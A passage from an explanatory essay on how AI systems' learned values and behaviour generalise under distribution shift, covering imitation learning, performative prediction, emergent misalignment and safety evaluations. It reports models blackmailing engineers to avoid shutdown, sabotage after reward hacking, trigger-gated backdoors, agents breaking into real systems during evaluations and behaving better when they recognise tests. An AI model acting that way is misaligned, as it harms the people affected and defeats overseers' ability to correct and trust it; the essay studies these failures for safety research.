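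A student can also stay ahead of its teacher when both have got worse, so a comparison with large models trained on the original labels is stronger evidence. Plain students fell short of these models by an average of 1.0 point on their own dataset and 6.4 points on the others. Learning from a weak teacher accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points. The remaining 5.2 or so persisted with accurate labels, so most of the loss comes from the change of dataset.

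The remedy, called ANCHOR, penalises changes in the student's internal activations. The student and a frozen copy of the original model both process each answer, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between their last-layer activations. The idea is that the original model already represents much of what matters for judging answers, and that training on one dataset may overwrite some of it. Unlike the divergence penalty, which limits changes in a policy's outputs, this penalty limits changes inside the reward model.

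ANCHOR came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods, and in one representative run it added about 14% to training time. It cut the average shortfall on other datasets only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. In the HelpSteer3 example it made transfer worse, and the student fell below its teacher whatever the penalty strength or choice of layer. Stopping training early, or penalising changes in the weights instead of the activations, recovered part of the benefit.

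The six datasets differ in their prompts, writing styles and annotation rules, so the results do not show how much of the loss comes from covariate shift and how much from annotators applying different standards. Preserving the original model's representations could not be enough in the latter case. The datasets were also external, and none of the shifts arose from a policy searching for high scores. Optimisation could well cause a larger loss, because it favours answers that the reward model overrates.

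### Why an imitator's errors compound

In each of these experiments, someone other than the system supplied the prompts. When a system acts over many steps, each action affects what it sees next, so its cases are no longer independent. The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions.

Suppose a policy copies an expert over a task of T steps. On the situations the expert meets, it chooses a different action with an average probability of ε. Each step costs between 0 and 1. As long as the policy agrees with the expert, it stays in the situations it trained on. The probability that it departs from the expert's path at some point is at most the sum of the error probabilities over all the steps, which is Tε. After a departure it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training guarantees nothing, so in the worst case it pays the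 full cost of every step, at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Tε · T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 10. If the same errors were independent and each added only 1 to the cost, the expected cost would be Tε = 0.1, one hundredth as much.

A task can reach the larger figure. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never again on the expert's path, so its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. If an error at the first step causes failure at all 100 steps, the expected number of failed steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly and each causes failure at all the remaining steps, the expected number is about 5, which still grows with the square of T. In both cases, accuracy on held-out situations from the expert's path would be 99.9%.

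Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and prove a better one for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

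u · T · ε.

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement matters only if the two disagree, which happens with an average probability of ε, and then it adds at most u to the total loss. If the expert can undo any mistake with a loss of 1, the bound is 0.1 in the example. But u can be as large as T, which makes the bound 10 again. Practising on its own mistakes therefore helps a policy much less if the mistakes are irreversible. For example, an assistant can redraft a clumsy letter to a landlord, but if it has sent notice that the tenant is leaving, even an expert may not be able to save the tenancy.

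### Correcting the learner where it goes

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data from the situations the policy itself reaches. The policy first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it met with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

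In one experiment, Ross and colleagues taught a program to steer a kart around a track floating in space, using a human driver as the expert. More demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls. The expert's laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the program no longer fell off after 15 rounds, each of which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images.

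A program that learned to play Super Mario Bros. from demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before it reached them, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free of one. When trained with DAgger, the program ran into obstacles, the expert supplied the right action there, and the program learned to free itself.

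DAgger helped much less in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the program could use its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The program's earlier outputs made up only a small part of its input, so its mistakes could not move that input far from the training data.

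DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the policy reaches, including bad ones. Its guarantee also requires that some available policy does well across all the collected situations. The equivalent for a reward model is to gather fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers from time to time and retrain on them. Gao and colleagues estimate what this gains by assuming that every new reward model has the same a and b, and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. Splitting a distance d into k rounds then raises the final gold score by

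b · d · log k.

The policy could move k times as far before its score peaked, because each new reward model restarts the curve. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail once the rounds become very short, but they did not test it. The calculation also assumes that annotators judge the new answers as well as the old ones, which is doubtful when the new answers are more technical or persuasive.

### The incentive to change one's own inputs

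A system can cause a shift that improves its own measured performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making users more predictable. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the mix of users changes, which is covariate shift. If repeated exposure makes the remaining readers more interested in such articles, the relation between users and clicks changes, which is concept shift.

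Such shifts are not always bad. A collision warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. The news system is a problem because its score does not distinguish between the two ways of raising it. Any system that learns from human feedback has the same problem, since changing what people want can be easier than giving them what they wanted. The reward model that gave extra points to answers about wills created a similar incentive.

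Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm would not pick the behaviour up even with unlimited training. They built a simple prediction task to test which algorithms leave the incentive hidden. Two numbers vary randomly around zero and the loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimises the expected loss at the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other stop varying at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's whole variance from the loss later, so it lowers the total loss over time if that variance is somewhat larger than 0.25.

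Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts predictions to reduce the current loss, regardless of how they affect later data. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The outer loop compares learners after their earlier predictions have taken effect, so it can favour those that made the task easier. This led to high failure rates, although the loss function was unchanged.

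A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past choices. Cooperating benefits the agent in the next round, but an agent that maximises only its current reward should always defect. Some learning algorithms cooperated even though the researchers had set them to ignore future rewards. One was Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, so an outer loop is not the only way to reveal such an incentive.

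In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training also made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would affect users, it shows that the choice of algorithm can increase such drift, but not how large the drift is on real platforms. As a fix, they proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits later from changes it made earlier. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

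Developers can run an outer loop unintentionally. If a company releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users give the best ratings after three months, it may select a version that has changed what its users expect, even though no version's training rewarded this.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that judges a customer likely to default will charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions of this kind performative. Each setting θ of the model's parameters produces its own distribution D(θ) once people start using the model. The loss that matters is the performative risk, which is the model's average loss on the data that result from its own use:

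PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The usual response to a shift is to retrain on recent data, which produces a further shift. Perdomo and colleagues ask whether this process converges. They call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining.

They illustrate it with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is

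½ + μx + εθx,

where μ is the natural bias and ε is the influence of the prediction. (This ε has nothing to do with the imitator's error rate.) If the current model has the parameter θ, the best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ. Setting this equal to θ gives the stable point:

θ = μ/(1 − ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a model that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and approaches 0.267. Each round of retraining cuts the distance to that limit by three quarters. At the stable point, the model predicts a 76.7% chance of heads when x = 1, which matches how often the coin comes up heads.

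The stable model does not have the lowest performative risk, however. Under squared error, the risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. That model predicts heads with a probability of 90% when x = 1, although the true probability is then only 80%. Its predictions are less accurate, but they push the coin towards one side, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Its risk is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. So a learner that fully minimised performative risk would give the false forecast. This is the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe, in a case simple enough to solve by hand.

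Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, it must be strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), and small changes in the model must have only small effects on the data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) restates the theorem and adds that the stable point is unique. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks generally violate the second condition because their loss is not convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights.

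A stable point can give false reassurance about learned values. Suppose a widely used assistant gradually accustoms people to flattering answers, and its developers keep retraining the reward model on users' latest judgements. At a stable point, the reward model would fit those judgements as well as it could, and further retraining would change nothing. But the assistant would have influenced the people making the judgements, and its first users might have rejected the values it ended up with. The coin's stable point of 0.267 likewise differs from its natural bias of 0.2, and no test on current data would reveal the difference.

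### Drift through memory

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that using the same model at two times produces the same distribution of data. An agent with a memory could violate this assumption even if nobody retrains it. Many language model agents can save notes about their work and read them in later sessions. The weights stay fixed, but with each session the input contains more text the agent wrote.

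Such a memory could plausibly carry an agent gradually away from the situations in its training, though this is a hypothesis based on an analogy with the imitator, not a measured result. Suppose a housing adviser's agent wrongly notes that a certain landlord responds only to threats. In the next session, it reads the note and drafts a harsher letter. The landlord sends a hostile reply, which the agent records as confirmation. If the probability of writing a lasting, misleading note is 0.001 per session, the probability of writing at least one in 500 sessions is about 39%, and each such note can affect every later session. An agent that behaved well in tests with an empty memory might therefore behave differently after a year of use.

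The handwriting experiment suggests that the size of the effect would depend on how much of the agent's input is its own earlier output. This share was small for the letter-reading program, but it could be most of the text that an agent with long notes reads. However, a memory can also contain corrections from users, and an agent that rereads its notes critically may recover from its mistakes, which would keep u small in Ross and colleagues' bound. Developers could test the hypothesis by giving an agent the same cases twice, once with an empty memory and once with notes from months of real use. Some differences would be useful learning, so a person would still have to judge which answers had become worse.

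## How far values trained into language models carry over

Language models learn about human values in pretraining, and several teams have measured how far this knowledge fills gaps in the examples used to train them afterward. Some used the method of the CoinRun experiment, making two goals coincide in the training examples and then separating them in testing.

### Deep values tied to surface features

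In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. Each prompt listed up to 40 choices that one user had made between two AI agents for a job such as reviewing contracts. The agents she chose always combined the same deep value with the same surface feature. For example, she might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally. The last question swapped the surface features, and the model had to predict whether she would choose the harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or the justice-minded agent that writes formally.

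In about 105,000 predictions on the benchmark, the models followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature 70% of the time. Every model followed the value less often than the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Of the values tested, the models followed tradition most often, at 51%.

Prompts with 40 examples gave almost the same score as prompts with only a few, which is unsurprising because none of the examples separated the value from the feature. Telling the models outright to follow the deep value raised the score only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the surface features kept appearing in their reasoning.

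A low score does not always mean the model made a mistake, because someone who has chosen the formal agent 40 times may like formality itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their perfect correlation between value and feature as a worst case. In a related check, people predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so they did not have to infer it. The models predicted another person's choices from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, so the result is evidence about the inductive bias of already trained models but only weak evidence about the values those models act on. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier.

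### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, training them further on a small dataset of computer code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, on subjects such as power and social views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later teams produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

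In a replication reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

In these cases the trained behaviour generalised too broadly, whereas in most of the earlier examples good behaviour did not generalise broadly enough. The cause is similar, because "write insecure code" and "do harm" both fit the training examples, and the models moved towards the broader rule. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a developer who tested them without it would have found nothing wrong.

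In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm from fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples spreads by similarity to the training data. They dispute a popular explanation, that the model has learned to imitate many characters from its training text and the harmful examples make it take on a malicious one. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the models on the harmful examples and on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site, and used the models' internal activations to measure each prompt's distance from the centre of the harmful examples. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model grade how harmful the answers to the 822 prompts were.

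Harm fell with distance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Herd's description of training data as an island did not include such measurements. However, the fine-tuning data here were harmful, so the models did less harm on prompts further from those data. If good behaviour fades with distance in the same way, distance would be a danger, but the experiment did not test that.

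The correlation also makes the harm from a single prompt look more predictable than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and for each model they reported the network layer where it was strongest. Distance did not reliably predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random fragment to the end of a question barely changed its meaning but could greatly change the harm score.

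The rate of misaligned answers also fell, by an average of 52.5%, when the researchers rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. For comparison, they tested models that had only been prompted to be evil, and found no consistent relation between harm and distance. This difference from the fine-tuned models is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces a model's whole character, though a malicious character might still appear more strongly in answers to familiar prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the harm is uneven and that activations recorded before fine-tuning help to predict it.

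Benign training can have harmful side effects too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and punitiveness by 0.62. Training on virtue ethics made the models more spiteful. Across all the methods the researchers tried, a typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change.

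Such side effects are hard to predict. The best predictor of how fine-tuning would change one model was how the same fine-tuning changed other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, which was given only a description of the experiment, had a correlation of about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the figures for individual traits are uncertain.

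### Safety training that covered only chat

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether ordinary training could have a similar effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage.

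The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools such as a code editor. More varied safety training helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped, because it stopped the cheating from leading to other misaligned behaviour.

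A model trained to cheat can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or a general tendency to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for the general tendency in two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It used synthetic documents to change what these models and their original versions believed about the grader. The cheating models' behaviour depended more on these beliefs. A model with this tendency could behave well while it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, and differently otherwise.

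A gap between chat and agentic work had already appeared in Anthropic's released models. In one set of tests, a model in a fictional scenario learns that its operators plan to shut it down and can prevent this, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have picked it up from the rest of its training. The safety training also might not have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on what it had read, including science fiction about rogue AIs.

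They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety data at the time were chats without tools. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that training was causing it. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character it had played in training. If this diagnosis is right, the blackmail was an example of what the commenter told Turner to expect, which is that inductive bias determines behaviour in situations the model's experience didn't cover.

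### Training with principles and reasons

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence that safe behaviour can carry over. The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against deceiving people before it acts. They then tested it in 26 evaluations unlike its training. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. A few serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested.

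Kutasov and colleagues compared ways to close the gap they had found in Claude. They generated scenarios similar to the shutdown tests, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to them, and measured how often it still misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
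| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons, in similar scenarios | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of refusals in situations almost identical to the tests helped little, but it helped much more when the responses also explained why the refusal was right. The last row is the strongest evidence of transfer. In those examples the model only advises a person facing a dilemma, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself and had tools to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%.

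After training directly on the test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations further from its training. Its low blackmail rate had therefore become a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues also had success training models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company was testing its own product.

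Documents of this kind can also determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

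The same team then applied the method to tests like those Claude 4 had failed. They used documents to teach two Qwen models a set of principles about self-preservation, then trained the models on short example conversations. Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. A comparison method based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, but matched the team's method in the second model when given enough example conversations.

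Li, Wichers and colleagues also varied the principles themselves. Models that learned rules without explanations sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. One model did this in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 2% when the documents explained the reasons behind each rule, and to 12% when the rules were broken down into many more detailed ones.

Developers may not have to settle all the principles before training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt. These models followed new principles better and committed fewer serious violations than models given the same principles as ordinary instructions. Both advantages extended to finance and medicine, which the training did not cover. A user with unusual needs could then supply the missing values in the prompt, as long as someone has written them down.

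Good behaviour can also survive later training for a different goal. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that trained language-model agents first to be safe, on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and then to be helpful. The researchers expected the second stage to undo most of the first, as it often does in chat models, but 84% of the safety gains remained. The experiment does not show how the agents would behave on other kinds of task.

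The evidence from agents is less favourable for new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learners that imitated a safe teacher with learners that imitated a teacher who ignored safety. Both did equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new ones. The proposed explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. If so, more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough to make agents safe on new ones.

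### How little conflicting data can undo the effect

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined whether values taught through documents hold up when later training is imperfect. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, and another on documents about dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

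In tests where following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest crew, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive and repeated the training. After this, the first group followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

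An ideal learner would react just as strongly. Suppose it considers only the two rules and expects a dispatcher to break either rule 1% of the time. An ambiguous example leaves the odds between them unchanged. An example in which the dispatcher chooses the cheapest crew against the charter has a probability of 99% under one rule and 1% under the other, so after k such examples

odds for the charter = initial odds / 99ᵏ.

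Even if the initial odds were a million to one in favour of the charter, four examples would overturn them, since 99⁴ is about 96 million. The 164 examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives, and they all favoured the same one. For the same reason, placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels did much to teach the right goal.

The ideal learner does not explain every result, however. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured the cheapest crew, the evidence should have cancelled out and left the model with the motive it had read about, but both motives weakened. Real training data probably contain some examples that reward the wrong motive, and nobody has balanced them with examples that reward the right one.

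Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow clauses of the charter that the training documents covered but fine-tuning did not demonstrate. The models fully followed the five clauses that fine-tuning did demonstrate. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This is discouraging for developers who hope to train behaviour they cannot demonstrate by describing it.

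The documents also had much less influence when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations for the later training. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. In conversation, models trained on the 2% of conflicting examples endorsed the charter about as often as those that were not, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

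Most of these results come from a single training run in one invented world, and Baines and colleagues accept that AI companies may have better methods. They cite mixed results from the companies. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during later training in reasoning, and that the documents did not clearly improve behaviour in more realistic tests. Anthropic found that the effects lasted, but the reinforcement learning in its experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The companies' results would be consistent if the documents keep their influence on a model unless later training rewards different behaviour.

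### Goal misgeneralization outside video games

Plaut has written that he knows of demonstrations of goal misgeneralization only in video games. To be a counterexample, a language model would have to pursue a wrong goal competently after training on correct feedback.

One direct challenge comes from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), which describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and this also changed their behaviour on other kinds of data. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization in a language model, but the example only weakly meets the competence requirement because choosing the first option takes no skill.

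The trading experiment is a better example. Choosing the cheapest crew requires comparing bids, which the models did reliably. If the developer intended the models to follow the charter, every ambiguous example was correct. The models that had read about cheap crews still pursued a different goal in 92% of the test cases, but the researchers had planted that goal.

Emergent misalignment is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the examples that cause it are themselves harmful, so the training feedback was not correct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the two as forms of unintended generalization, which is reasonable as a broad label. The blackmail by Claude 4 is closer to goal misgeneralization, because nobody deliberately trained the models to do it and they carried out their plans competently. The explanation is that training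 had taught the models too little about such situations, and it is not clear that they had learned any particular proxy goal.

Plaut's statement is therefore too strong for experiments designed to produce the failure. It is still nearly true for models that companies build for use, and none of these studies has found a case in such models as clear as the coin example.

### Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

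In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested models from six developers in simulations designed to bring out misbehaviour. It looked for models that comply with harmful requests and for models that do harm in pursuit of their own motives. Such tests show which failures are possible, but not how often they would happen in normal use.

Some failures happened outside simulations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security evaluations it had set up incorrectly. In its assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted boundaries.

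Anthropic is addressing two different causes of misbehaviour. It is removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, which would do harm even if training and use were identical. It is also expanding its alignment training, which would help if the earlier training had not covered the situations in which the misbehaviour occurred.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. This too suggests that the behaviour came more from what training had rewarded than from unfamiliar surroundings.

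In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI found the problem before release, so the case does not show good behaviour in tests failing to carry over to use. The model's training may not have covered the situations in the tests, or it may have rewarded finishing a task more than staying within limits, and the reported facts fit either explanation.

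## What good behaviour in tests shows about deployment

Companies use tests partly to decide whether to release a model. An online exchange about *Learning the prior* (2020), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, helps show when such tests are reliable. *Learning the prior* proposed training a network to predict what a person would conclude about a question after studying many background assumptions. People could supply such conclusions for any question, so the training questions could resemble those the network would answer in use. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the two sets of questions can never be identically distributed, because developers train the network on one and rely on its answers to the other. A system might treat them differently for that reason alone.

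### Which distributions have to match

Hubinger went on to suggest that the held-out validation cases have to match those in deployment, but the training cases do not. Rohin Shah, lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the more general point, which Hubinger agreed with, that matching training to validation matters for capability because it makes the test score high, while matching validation to deployment matters for safety because it makes the score a good guide to behaviour in deployment.

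Suppose developers train an assistant on English tenancy law and then release it in Scotland, where the law is different. If they test it on English cases, it will score well but may then fail in Scotland without warning. Testing it on Scottish cases would show them whether it does badly before anyone relies on it.

Hubinger proposed checking a random sample of the system's answers during use, so that the sample would come from the deployment distribution whatever the system had trained on. Shah objected that this was just ordinary validation, since the guarantee still comes from independent draws from one distribution. Hubinger largely accepted this but saw a further advantage. The person checking an answer would not have to work out the correct one independently, because it would be enough for the system to give a justification that convinced them.

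Shah pointed out that this assumes an answer is right whenever a person is convinced of it. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that other proposals for supervising advanced systems make the same assumption. The objection is serious for learned values. A checker could easily approve the answer that cites an invented law, for the same reason the reward model did. Random sampling removes the difference between test cases and real ones, but it does not correct errors that the checker shares with the people who trained the system.

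The system must also be unable to predict which answers people will check. If people check an answer after it takes effect, they can only measure harm that has already happened.

### What 3,000 clean tests guarantee

Hubinger acknowledged that random checks give only an average-case guarantee. This kind of guarantee limits how often a system fails, or its average loss, over a distribution of situations. A worst-case guarantee limits the loss in every situation in some set, including the rarest.

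The difference matters even if the IID assumption holds perfectly. Suppose that a system fails in a share p of real uses and that developers test it on n independent draws from the deployment distribution. The probability that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

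p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. (Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't use the fact that there were no failures, gives a limit of about 2.5%.) If people then use the system ten million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but these tests are not enough to show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developers would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses.

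Correlation between cases weakens the guarantee, as it does with judgements from a small group of annotators. If the 3,000 tests are 60 variations on each of 50 scenarios, the limit could rise to about 6%.

Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable depends on what the failures are. Ten thousand clumsy letters to landlords in ten million uses would be a nuisance. But if the system does something disastrous in one kind of situation that occurs once in ten million uses, the chance of meeting that situation at least once is 0.03% in 3,000 random tests and 63% in ten million uses. Developers can search for such situations deliberately, as the adversary in minimax regret does. They then learn more about the worst case, but the results no longer estimate how often the system fails in use.

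### When greater ability brings new options

The rule of three assumes that developers can draw their tests from the deployment distribution. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a reason they may be unable to. He calls it a "context disaster" when a system behaves well during development but causes bad outcomes once it is more capable or has more freedom to act. He compares testing to drawing samples from a barrel, which supports a statistical guarantee about that barrel but not about a different one.

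The argument does not require the system's goal to change. Let U be the goal the system pursues and V what people want, scaled so that V = 0 if nobody runs the system at all. Let Π be the set of policies the system is able to think of and carry out. It chooses the policy π\* in Π with the highest expected U. During development Π is small, and

E[V | π\*] > 0,

so people are glad to have the system. Later it has a larger set of policies, Π′, and picks the best of those, π′. Adding options can't lower the highest achievable U, but it puts no lower limit on V, so it is possible that

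E[V | π′] < 0.

Yudkowsky's example is a system with the goal of producing smiles. While its abilities are limited, the best way to do this is to make people happy. If it later becomes able to build objects molecule by molecule, it can produce far more smiles by making tiny smiling faces, which are of no value to anyone. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied failed in a similar way, because a wider search found more answers that they overrated.

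Yudkowsky accepts that mathematics alone does not settle how likely a system that behaves well in tests is to behave badly in deployment. Tests can be informative about deployment if the two are similar enough, and he thinks there must be specific reasons to expect a difference. Developers can also repeat their tests after each increase in the system's ability. This would help if harmful options first appeared on a small scale, where people could notice them and respond.

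A milder version of the problem has already occurred. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and good results from tests of shorter tasks did not carry over to longer ones. OpenAI discovered failures that its existing tests had missed while only a few people inside the company had access to the model. It then paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

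### High stakes and the absence of supervision

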